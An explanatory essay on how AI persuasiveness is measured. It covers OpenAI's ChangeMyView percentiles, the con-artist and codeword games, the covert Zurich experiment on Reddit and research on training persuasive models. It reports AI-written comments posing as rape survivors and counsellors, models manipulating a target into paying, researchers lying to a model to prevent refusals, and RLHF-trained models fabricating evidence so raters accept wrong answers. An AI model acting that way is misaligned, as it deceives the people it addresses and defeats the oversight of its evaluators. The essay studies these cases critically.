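Real marks from 1 to 5 don't form a smooth bell curve, and many replies will get the same mark. OpenAI didn't explain how it counted ties, which could matter a lot. For example, human and model replies might have the same spread of marks, with 10% getting a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5. A random model reply would then tie with a random human reply 26% of the time and beat it 37% of the time. The model's percentile would be 50, as it should be, if ties counted as half a win, but only 37 if they counted for nothing. That is close to GPT-3.5's score of 38, even though the model in this example is exactly as good as the human writers.

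The scale's maximum also limits how high a percentile a model can reach. With the same human marks, a model that got a 5 every time would reach only the 90th percentile if ties counted for nothing and the 95th if they counted as half. The plateau between 80 and 90 may therefore partly reflect this limit, and the absence of scores above 95 is less reassuring than it appears.

OpenAI could have reduced both problems by having several people grade each reply and averaging their marks, but this would have changed the percentile. Suppose that a model's replies are better than human ones by one point on average, and that quality within each group has a standard deviation of half a point. Suppose also that an individual evaluator's mark differs from a reply's true quality with a standard deviation of one point. With one evaluator per reply, the model would score about 74. With five, the same replies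 would score about 85, because averaging removes much of the noise. A fixed boundary such as the 95th percentile has a clear meaning only if the number of evaluators per reply is fixed too, and OpenAI didn't publish that number.

### The evaluators and the baseline

The people who graded the replies hadn't written the posts, so they were in effect predicting someone else's reaction. Someone who always keeps their shoes on in other people's homes may find a rebuttal to the post about shoes very persuasive because they already agree with it. The same rebuttal may not persuade the poster, who has a reason for the rule, perhaps a crawling baby. Real deltas would be better evidence. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) later tested whether AI-written replies posted on the forum would earn them.

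It is also unclear how good the human replies were. In describing the test's steps, OpenAI wrote that it had collected "persuasive human responses", but in defining the percentile it referred to "a randomly selected human response". Both descriptions would be accurate if OpenAI drew replies at random from a set already chosen for persuasiveness. Outscoring 80–90% of the replies is impressive if they had all won deltas, but less so if they included ordinary comments, some of them short and hastily written.

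The models may also have scored higher because their replies tend to be complete, orderly and grammatical. An evaluator with a rubric may reward these qualities even if they wouldn't sway the original poster. OpenAI didn't say whether it matched the replies for length or whether anyone checked their facts. Anthropic's study had already shown that invented evidence can be very persuasive, so a high score for persuasiveness doesn't establish that an argument is honest.

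The test's results are hard to match to the framework's levels. In the cards for both o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI rated the model Medium and described its arguments as similarly persuasive to human text on the same topics. A model that outscores human replies 80–90% of the time is more persuasive than that, at least to the evaluators. OpenAI added that neither model outperformed top human writers, which fits the scores more closely and suggests that Medium covered everything from a typical writer to a very good one.

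OpenAI published no rule for what percentile would count as High. Its Safety Advisory Group treated test results as indicators and interpreted them before settling on a level. This is sensible when a single test can't capture a risk, but it meant outsiders couldn't predict what result would have stopped a release. Even a score of 99 would show only that a model's replies were rated more persuasive than nearly all the Reddit replies in the sample, not that the model could swing an election.

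OpenAI uses the word "superhuman" in two senses, which adds to the confusion. In the framework, it described the Critical level as a superhuman persuasive threat, meaning the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. In the system cards, the word refers to very high ratings for replies to Reddit posts. A model could easily meet the second standard without coming close to the first.

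### Do ratings predict changed minds?

How useful the percentile is as a warning depends on whether replies with higher ratings also change more minds. Testing this requires studies that compare messages, because the correlation Dillard and colleagues found is across readers.

Daniel O'Keefe reviewed such studies in *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018), gathering 151 cases in which researchers had both ratings and actual effects for a pair of messages. The higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of them. A coin flip would be right 50% of the time, so a campaign gains very little by choosing between two drafts based on which one people say is more persuasive.

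David Broockman and colleagues reached a similar result with newer data in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024). They asked campaign professionals and members of the public to predict the effects of 172 political messages, and compared the predictions with the results of large experiments. Both groups did barely better than chance. OpenAI's evaluators had a similar task, since they also had to judge how well a text would persuade someone else.

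The percentile still has some value despite these findings. The messages in such studies are often similar in quality, since professionals wrote many of them, and the differences in their effects are small, so it is hard to judge which will work better. The gap between GPT-3.5 and o1 on OpenAI's test is about two standard deviations of ratings, and it is averaged over many replies, which largely cancels out random errors in individual judgements. The incoherent or irrelevant replies that lose marks are probably also less effective than the good ones.

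However, averaging doesn't remove errors that all the evaluators share. If people consistently overestimate the effect of polished prose, every fluent model will get too high a score, and collecting another 3,000 evaluations won't correct this. This is the main reason to doubt that models in the 80–90 range changed minds more effectively than the human writers. Anthropic measured actual attitude shift and found no significant difference between Claude 3 Opus and people. That contrast is what one would expect if ratings exaggerate persuasiveness, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the two studies used different models, topics and human writers, and Anthropic's writers were competing for a bonus.

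Ratings still have practical advantages. They require far fewer people, because two texts often differ more in how readers rate them than in how much they change readers' attitudes. A researcher needs only about ten ratings per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.29 standard deviations. The researcher needs nearly 1,600 people per group for the same chance of detecting a difference in attitude shift of 0.1 standard deviations, which would not be unusual for two competent texts. With ratings, a developer can also test several versions of a model in the weeks before a release, without misleading anyone or talking them out of a belief.

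A developer could therefore use ratings for screening. A model whose arguments readers rate as weak is unlikely to write very effective propaganda. If readers rate the arguments highly, the developer should measure changes in attitude or behaviour before judging how dangerous the model is. But even a low score would give limited reassurance, because evaluators read a single reply and couldn't respond to it. In the UK AI Security Institute's research on political persuasion, which its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises, the most effective persuasion took place in long conversations full of information.

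Ratings are easier to justify as a measure of writing. Someone who wants help with a letter to the council or a debate speech cares whether readers will find it convincing, and OpenAI asked readers how convincing they found the arguments. The percentile is evidence that these models could write short arguments that most people would consider better than those of Reddit users. It doesn't measure whether the arguments were accurate or whether the models could write well in other forms.

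### Political messages and two games

OpenAI also ran three other persuasion tests. The overview tables of both cards list what each test measures: "argumentative reasoning" for ChangeMyView, "politically persuasive writing" for a test of political messages, "manipulation" for a game called MakeMePay, and "social engineering" for another called MakeMeSay. The labels suggest that OpenAI regarded ChangeMyView as a test of a respectable skill, but it used all four results in a single rating for persuasion risk.

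In the test of political messages, people saw two short social media posts by different models and chose the more persuasive one. Both posts supported the same side and came from the same prompt. The prompts called for strategies including logic, sarcasm, disparagement and going viral, so the test mixed reasoned argument with less admirable methods. OpenAI gave only overall win rates, so readers can't tell which strategy worked.

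In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 without safety mitigations won 47.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o. In January 2025, it reported that o1 won 53.3%. By the formula above, these are gaps of about a tenth of a standard deviation in opposite directions. OpenAI used the latest versions of released models for comparison, so either model may have changed between the two reports. Chance may also explain some of the difference, because it takes nearly 900 comparisons to distinguish 53.3% reliably from an even split. The safest conclusion is that readers found the two models about equally persuasive.

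The released version of o1 wasn't in the December results because it refused to write the political messages. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models to refuse some political persuasion, but later noted that they didn't refuse the ChangeMyView task. So in practice OpenAI treated arguing for a candidate as a risk while offering users help with arguments about shoes, although both tasks require much the same ability.

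The two games had no human participants. In MakeMePay, the con artist's target was always GPT-4o, which had instructions to use its imaginary $100 rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each con artist and recorded how often GPT-4o paid and what share of the available $100,000 it gave away.

The version of o3-mini without safety mitigations got paid in 79% of its games but collected only 9% of the money, or roughly $11 per successful game. The released version of o1 got paid in 27% of games and collected 4%, or about $15 per success. A con artist who asks for less will succeed more often, so the success rate and the share of money collected can rank models differently. Small sums from many victims can still add up for a real fraudster, but the money in these games is imaginary, and people don't protect it as they do their savings.

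In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o, again the target, to say a secret codeword such as "crate". GPT-4o is told about the game only at the end, when it tries to guess the codeword. The other model wins only if GPT-4o said the word first and can't identify it. The unmitigated o3-mini won 73% of the time.

This game comes closer to manipulation than the ChangeMyView test does, because success depends on hiding the purpose of the conversation. But the stakes are very low, since getting someone to mention a crate doesn't require them to believe anything false or do anything they would regret. OpenAI considered the game a useful baseline for persuasive harm partly because a request to play it doesn't break any of the model's rules, which made refusals less of a problem. Other developers' models have since refused to play, however.

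### What OpenAI reported afterwards

OpenAI's next system card after o3-mini's covered deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports. All the models in the comparison again scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles on ChangeMyView. OpenAI rated the tool Medium for persuasion but said it was reconsidering how to assess the risk. A rating of one reply doesn't measure several factors that matter in real influence operations. The operations OpenAI had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, and their effect also depended on how the content was personalised and distributed.

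OpenAI also pointed out that deep research wrote impressive arguments but was slow, expensive and wordy. Someone running a mass campaign would probably choose a cheaper model. This follows from the framework's original reasoning that persuasive text is dangerous largely because it is cheap. The percentile doesn't account for cost or speed, so a reply that takes a few seconds scores the same as an equally persuasive one that takes half an hour.

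The tool's other scores show how little the tests had in common, so judging its writing and judging its ability to swindle require different tests. Despite its strong arguments, deep research won only 24% of its MakeMeSay games, fewer than GPT-4o. In MakeMePay it received payment in 36% of games, but OpenAI reported in the card for GPT-4.5 that deep research had collected 21% of the money, the largest share of any model compared.

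GPT-4.5 was paid more often, in 57% of games, but raised less in total. OpenAI's researchers read the conversations and found that it had developed a strategy of asking for as little as $2 or $3. GPT-4.5 also won 72% of its MakeMeSay games. OpenAI described this as state-of-the-art performance, although about a month earlier the unmitigated o3-mini had done slightly better at MakeMeSay and been paid far more often.

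OpenAI dropped the ChangeMyView test from the GPT-4.5 card. It had already left the political messages out of the deep research card, so the only persuasion tests it listed for GPT-4.5 were the two games against GPT-4o. OpenAI had defined its Medium rating by comparison with an opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person. It gave GPT-4.5 that rating too, without reporting a test in which anyone read the model's writing.

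The card for o3 and o4-mini, published on 16 April 2025, was the first under a new version of the framework. In it, OpenAI (2025) assessed the models for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but reported no persuasion tests. OpenAI had dropped persuasion as a category the day before. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead address those risks through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models.

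## The University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the live forum without disclosing that AI had written them. The people who had written the original posts judged these replies, whereas in OpenAI's test the posters never saw the models' replies. Users awarded deltas to replies that changed their minds, and according to the researchers' unpublished draft, the AI replies won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment on 26 April 2025, and within days the researchers had decided not to publish their results.

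### How the experiment worked

The draft *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the researchers' method. A model first screened out new posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023, because the models writing the replies might not have that knowledge. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.

In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. Both conditions used a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all now several generations old. For the "community aligned" condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on past replies that had won deltas, to match the forum's style.

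For each post, the system generated 16 replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The researchers said one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content. An account then posted the winning reply after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, so they could still post but nobody else could see what they wrote. The other 13 together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that gets about 7,000 a day.

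The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. The draft covers only 1,061 posts, perhaps because the researchers wrote it before the experiment ended.

### The delta rates

| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among frequent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99th |
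| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98th |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88th |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% | – |

The frequent users in the last column had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The researchers also compared the replies with those of "experts", frequent users who had won at least 30 deltas before that year. Personalised replies ranked in the 98th percentile of this group, generic replies in the 96th and community-aligned replies in the 75th.

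Personalisation made no clear difference. If the researchers divided the posts about equally, each condition had around 160, and the true effect of personalisation could be anything from about 7 percentage points worse to 10 points better. Much larger studies have found a small effect.

The model trained on winning replies did about half as well as the generic ones. This is surprising if replies succeed largely because of a style that a model can copy. But the conditions also used different models to write the replies, so the style may not explain the worse result.

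### What a delta adds to a rating

A delta is better evidence of influence than the marks in OpenAI's test because it comes from the person whose opinion is being discussed. But a poster can award one after conceding only a small point, and the researchers didn't follow up with posters to see whether the change lasted.

The delta rate and OpenAI's percentile also give very different numbers for the same advantage. Suppose 17% of model replies and 2.7% of human replies earn a delta. If model and human replies are paired at random, only the model's reply will have a delta in 16.5% of pairs, only the human's will in 2.2%, and the remaining 81% will be ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the model would score 57 on OpenAI's percentile, even though it earns deltas six times as often.

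Ratings would separate many of those tied replies. If the persuasiveness of replies follows a bell curve with the same spread for models and people, and a reply wins a delta when its persuasiveness exceeds a fixed threshold, the same delta rates would imply a gap of 0.97 standard deviations, or a percentile of 75. OpenAI had placed GPT-4o between the 80th and 90th percentiles, so the two results are closer than "six times" and "80–90" might suggest.

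### Was the comparison with people fair?

The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. This would have raised the models' rates if people who delete their posts are less likely to award deltas. Assuming the three conditions had equal numbers of posts, they won about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. If the other 583 posts had produced none, the overall rate would have been 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate. The rate based on The Decoder's totals is similar, at 7.7%. It is unclear from the draft whether the human baseline also excluded deleted posts, and therefore how much of this correction is needed.

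The models also had the advantage of choosing the best of 16 attempts and replying early, while many people write one reply, perhaps hastily, and may post it hours later. The researchers said that their results held after they accounted for the time between post and reply, but they gave no figures. Early challengers also win more deltas, and time is an imperfect measure of how many replies came first, because a popular post might attract ten replies in 15 minutes.

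In other respects, the researchers' method favored the human writers. They counted only direct replies to a post, which must challenge the post under the forum's rules, and credited each reply with any delta awarded in the discussion below it. Counting all comments would have lowered the human rate. *ARGUS* (2026) lists 11,643 deltas among 1,017,724 comments on the forum from 2013 to 2015, a rate of 1.1%. Compared with that rate, the generic replies would have looked 15 times as successful as human ones.

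The percentile ranking may have been less generous to human users. The researchers based it on the share of each user's comments that had won a delta, and didn't say whether they left out follow-up comments. If they counted them, someone who won a poster over with the fourth comment in an exchange would have a rate of only 25%. The AI accounts seldom got into long exchanges. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 AI comments from 1,515 threads, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission.

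Some of the replies counted as human may also have come from AI. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) pointed out that the analysis assumed nobody else on the forum was using AI. If one in ten of the baseline replies were AI-written and won deltas 17% of the time, the real human rate would be 1.1%, and the models' advantage would be larger than reported. If those AI-written replies won deltas less often than human ones, the advantage would be smaller than reported. Automated posters would be a more serious problem, since a delta from a bot is no evidence that a person changed their mind. Forum members asked how the researchers could rule this out.

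The figures make it likely that the AI replies won deltas at least twice as often as the average human reply. They are weaker evidence that the models could outargue the forum's best users, but later research makes this more plausible. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

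### The invented identities

Many of the replies relied on invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quoted comments from an account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder, another account claimed to have been a surrogate mother when arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

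Such claims are manipulative even if the rest of the argument is sound. Someone discussing surrogacy has good reason to give weight to a surrogate mother's experience. If that experience is invented, they are misled and have no practical way to find out.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments in the archive and checked samples of the labels by hand. They found that 42.9% of the comments claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity, 64.7% appealed to personal experience, and 74.8% appealed to outside sources such as studies or laws. Earlier research on the forum found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. However, those arguments came from other discussions, so different topics could explain some of the difference.

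The archive can't show how much the identities helped, because it doesn't record which condition each comment belonged to, and Jaidka and Ahmed studied the comments' wording rather than their success. About 43% of comments claimed an identity and about 15% won a delta, so the published figures are compatible with all of the deltas going to comments with invented identities, or none of them, though neither extreme is likely. A fair test of argumentative skill would have needed a condition in which the models could not make up facts about themselves.

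### Evidence of skill and an instance of manipulation

In the draft, the researchers wrote that the models had surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness" and that this ability could serve socially desirable ends. They also warned of election interference and urged platforms to develop ways to detect AI-written text. They said that the personalised replies were approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI. That claim is much too strong, because a high rank among Reddit commenters doesn't show that a model could cause a catastrophe.

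Readers of the comments also disagreed about them. The Atlantic's reporter read dozens and found most of them reasonable, agreeing more than once. The software developer Simon Willison, writing on the day of the disclosure in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, called them "grade A slop", meaning that nobody had requested them or knew what they were. Both can be right, because a comment can make a good argument and still deceive people about who is making it.

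The experiment showed that covert persuasion is easy to carry out. The researchers reported that no user had suspected AI of writing the comments, though Reddit caught most of the accounts, presumably by looking at more than the text. But the delta rates don't show how effective manipulation is, because they don't separate the effect of the deception from the effect of the arguments.

They are also weak evidence about hidden persuasion outside forums like this one. The authorship of the replies was hidden, but posters knew the replies were meant to persuade them because they had asked people to challenge their views. The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested persuasion that people hadn't asked for. For comparison, the study also had participants discuss universal basic income openly with a chatbot. A single conversation moved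 attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, far more than eight weeks of the hidden approach. Posters on r/ChangeMyView are more like the people in the open conversation.

### The researchers' defence and its critics

The researchers told the moderators that their experiment was "an ethical scenario" because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but thought the subject was important enough to justify it. They also argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so a study with informed consent could not show how people would respond to a malicious actor.

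This is a serious argument for not warning individual posters, but it doesn't justify the rest of the design. The researchers could have asked the moderators for permission without alerting the posters. The moderators said they would have refused, which may explain why the researchers didn't ask but doesn't excuse it. The researchers could also have kept the experiment secret without having the models pose as rape survivors. The posters had invited arguments on a forum that bans undisclosed AI, and can't reasonably be said to have invited made-up testimony.

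In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst set out the usual conditions for research without consent. The risk must be low, there must be no other way to do the study, and the knowledge gained must be valuable enough to justify waiving consent. Participants must also be told about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. If the research is on a community, the people responsible for that community must agree to it as well. Hurst thought the trauma therapist persona would probably have kept the study from being classified as low-risk, but accepted that an ethics committee might not have foreseen that persona.

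The researchers' manual review was not a strong safeguard either. They maintained that none of the comments argued for harmful positions, but The Decoder reported that one account had argued for killing people born with severe disabilities, and The Atlantic found one defending the theory that a controlled demolition destroyed the World Trade Center.

The researchers also lied to the model they used to profile posters. In the prompt, published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they told it that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They may have added this to prevent refusals.

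The moderators filed a complaint with the university. One of their objections, quoted by Search Engine Journal, was that the researchers had switched from arguments based on people's values, which the ethics committee had authorised, to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The moderators contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's test, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method is much safer for the forum's users, but it can't produce a real delta.

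Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there was no question that it was unethical. The information scientist Casey Fiesler told The Atlantic that it was far worse than Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' emotions, which altered what they saw in their news feeds.

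### The university's response and the aftermath

The ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies on reducing political polarisation. In the draft, the researchers said the committee had approved the study. The university later explained that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, though this advice was not binding.

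The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and asked to inform the forum's users. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish. The researchers refused, and the two sides negotiated for more than a month before the moderators went public. By then the university had formally warned the principal investigator but declined to block publication. It told the moderators in its reply that the project offered important insights and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal (quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

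After the public reaction, the researchers offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported. One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. Reddit banned the accounts and improved its detection tools.

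The university told Swissinfo, for *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on the project at the time. It said the researchers were therefore responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not yet opened a formal investigation, because she first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individual researchers.

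## Persuasive wording as a product feature and a training target

Many people openly ask language models for persuasive text, and for good reasons. A job applicant may want a cover letter, a patient an appeal against an insurer's refusal, a health department a leaflet about vaccination, and a shop an advertisement. They all need a text that changes what its reader does, so even a well-written appeal is of little use to the patient if the insurer still refuses to pay.

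Readers of such texts often have some protection too. An employer knows that a cover letter gives one side, can check its facts and will usually meet the applicant before hiring. The people on r/ChangeMyView who read invented testimony had no such protection. Readers can also benefit from being persuaded. Pauli and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3's pro-vaccination messages were more effective than those written by professionals.

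Wording can matter a great deal even when the facts stay the same. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1978 experiment in which someone asked to use a photocopier to copy five pages. The plain request succeeded 60% of the time. Adding that they were in a rush raised this to 94%, but adding only that they needed to make copies, which is true of everyone at a photocopier, raised it to 93%. More persuasive wording may give the reader a real reason or just something that sounds like one.

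### Learning from popular tweets

Singh and colleagues at Adobe treat persuasiveness as a quality that developers can train into a model. For this they needed pairs of texts that differed in wording and little else. Companies often post several versions of the same message, so the researchers collected 180 million tweets from business accounts and filtered them heavily. In a typical pair, both tweets came from the same account within 45 days of each other and had similar content, but one had clearly more likes. This left about 1.57 million pairs, some with images.

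The researchers call their main task "transsuasion". A model receives the less popular tweet of a pair, the account name and the date, and must write a version that will get more likes. They started with Vicuna-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small compared with commercial chatbots. They trained it to predict a tweet's likes, to write tweets for a given number of likes, and to turn the less popular tweet in a pair into the more popular one.

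Another model, the "Oracle", judged which of two tweets would do better. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A 100-point advantage therefore means a 64% chance of winning. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average ratings.

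| Writer | Average Elo rating | Chance of beating the less popular human tweet |
|---|---|---|
| More popular human tweet | 1357 | 90% |
| Trained 13B model, three rounds of revision | 1304 | 87% |
| Trained 13B model, one attempt | 1293 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 1251 | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 1213 | 79% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1187 | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1092 | 66% |
| Less popular human tweet | 979 | 50% |
| Vicuna-1.5 13B before this training | 877 | 36% |

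Training moved the small model from last place to first among the models, although it has only a 58% chance of beating GPT-4o. GPT-4o remained better at adapting a tweet for a different account's audience. Singh and colleagues conclude that persuasiveness does not depend on size alone. They note that the EU's AI Act and California's proposed SB-1047 singled out models by the amount of computation used to train them, and that such a rule would miss a small model with specialised training.

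The Oracle is a weak point in this evidence. The researchers trained it with the same method as their best model and on much of the same data, so its ratings may have been biased towards that model's style over GPT-4o's. It also identified the more popular of two human tweets only 81–82% of the time, even though its training data had included the test tweets. The ratings are good evidence that training made the small model write more like popular corporate tweets, but weaker evidence that real people would have preferred its tweets to GPT-4o's.

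A like also doesn't show that a tweet changed someone's mind, since they may have already agreed with it or liked it because it announces a competition. The pairs of tweets don't always isolate wording as well as intended. In one pair, a university's less popular tweet offered students things to do after their final exams, while the more popular one recommended ten hot springs nearby. The second probably did better because people like hot springs, rather than because of its wording.

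One of the trained model's rewrites shows that popular wording can be bad prose. A company selling house plans had described "an elegant 2-story, 4 bedroom plan with spacious rooms". The model's version began "Unbelievable how an everlasting first impression is created in these charming 2 stories". It left out the spacious rooms, the most useful detail for a buyer, and was harder to read than the original.

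Singh and colleagues also report that the skill carried over from Twitter to other kinds of text, but several of these tests asked the model to predict people's reactions rather than write anything. In one, it had to predict the final opinions of readers in Anthropic's 2024 study from their first opinions and the arguments they read. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the real answers, compared with 0.51 for GPT-4o and 0.07 for the untrained Vicuna. The model had learned something about readers, or at least about answering this kind of question. But most of those readers had moved by one point or not at all, so a model could have done well by repeating the first opinion.

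The researchers hope that persuasive models will help with advertising, drug addiction and reluctance to get vaccinated, but they warn of misinformation, political influence and consumer manipulation. They planned to release their data in stages and forbid its use for spam, deception, political campaigning and lobbying. Such conditions are hard to enforce once someone has a copy of the data, and the paper's main finding makes this worse, because a 13-billion-parameter model is cheap to train and run.

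### What makes wording sound persuasive

Pauli and colleagues studied how persuasive a text sounds, whether or not it persuades anyone. They started with short texts that already contained some persuasion: news with propaganda techniques, clickbait headlines, r/ChangeMyView comments, appeals for charity and excerpts from US presidential debates. GPT-4, LLaMA3 and Mixtral 8x7B, all now several generations old, rewrote each text to sound either more or less persuasive.

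Three raters compared each rewrite with its original, and the researchers converted these comparisons into scores from −3 to 3, where the extremes mean that one text sounds much more persuasive than the other. Their automatic scoring model predicted the average scores with a rank correlation of 0.85. Predictions based on text length alone had a correlation of 0.39, so the raters were not just choosing the longer text.

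The models were better at making text less persuasive than at making it more persuasive. When told to make a text less persuasive, they nearly always succeeded, according to the raters. Raters agreed less often that the models had made a text more persuasive, and for r/ChangeMyView comments their choices matched that instruction no better than chance. People on that forum already write to persuade, so the models may have had little to add.

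The models also made texts sound less persuasive when asked only to paraphrase them. For LLaMA3, human raters judged the originals to sound more persuasive by an average of 1.13 points. This may partly reflect the choice of texts, since a clickbait headline has more room to become calmer than more sensational. Still, someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an advertisement could get back one that sounds less persuasive.

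A persona could reverse this effect. When told to act as a tabloid magazine journalist, LLaMA3 tended to make texts sound more persuasive even if asked only to paraphrase them. It wrote far more soberly as a scientific magazine journalist. It also used more persuasive wording as an extreme right-wing or left-wing politician than as an ordinary one from either side. A company that builds a product on a language model can give it a persona in instructions that users never see, so a user who asks for a plain summary might get a slanted one without knowing why.

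Word choice helps explain the raters' responses. "Truly", "must", "shocking" and "absolutely" were typical of the more persuasive rewrites, and "might", "potentially" and "possible" of the less persuasive ones. Cutting a needless "potentially" is good editing, but in a leaflet about a drug's side effects, "might" may be the most important word in the sentence, and a model that removes it to sound more convincing makes the leaflet worse.

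One of the study's own examples has a similar problem. A commenter had argued that a man called Jerome would get a longer prison sentence than one called Brandon because of racism. LLaMA3's version introduced the claim with "research suggests", and all three raters found it more persuasive than the original. Such research may well exist, but the commenter hadn't mentioned any.

Pauli and colleagues warn that models may invent content when they rewrite a text to be more persuasive, but they didn't check whether this happened. They acknowledge that people could misuse their measure, but argue that the benefits are greater. Like Singh and colleagues, they cite the view, from a discussion of Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, that people who understand persuasion are better at recognising its tricks. This is a good argument for measuring persuasive language but a weaker one for training models to produce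 it, because training teaches the skill to the model rather than to its readers.

### Compelling prose in product announcements

When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it called the model its "most capable writing collaborator yet", able to turn rough ideas into "compelling, resonant writing with literary depth and rhythm". By then, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its safety framework, so the release included no new ChangeMyView percentile to compare with this praise.

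Such a percentile would have measured something different from what OpenAI claimed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI supported the claim with side-by-side comparisons of writing by GPT-5 and an earlier model, including poems and wedding toasts. A good toast moves the guests but isn't meant to change their minds about anything. A letter saying that the council will start issuing fines on Friday may change a lot of behaviour without any literary depth. Both texts can be called "compelling", so readers can easily mistake praise for a model's prose for a claim about its influence.

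Good writing and persuasiveness overlap in a cover letter or a speech, where rhythm and vivid detail hold attention long enough for the argument to work. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 claims to be a superior writing assistant* sensibly tested GPT-5 on creative writing, professional communication and persuasive content separately. Accuracy is a separate quality, and OpenAI reported that, with web search, GPT-5's answers were 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. That may matter more than better prose to someone appealing against an insurer's decision, because one false statement can defeat the appeal.

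### When training rewards convincing mistakes

A model can also become more persuasive without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people rate or compare a model's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. If the people judging can't spot a mistake, this process can reward a convincing wrong answer as much as a correct one.

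In a hypothetical example, a model answers half of its questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65%. If the model learns enough to answer 80% of the questions correctly, its approval rate rises to 74%. It could also reach 74% without learning anything about the subject, by making its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 68% of them. The reward is the same in both cases, and writing more convincing wrong answers may be easier to learn.

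*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens. In one task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

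The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on whether they passed two simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
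| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 pp | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 pp | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 pp | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF hardly made the models' answers more correct, but on the reading task it made their arguments more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. In one case, a model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the reader cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

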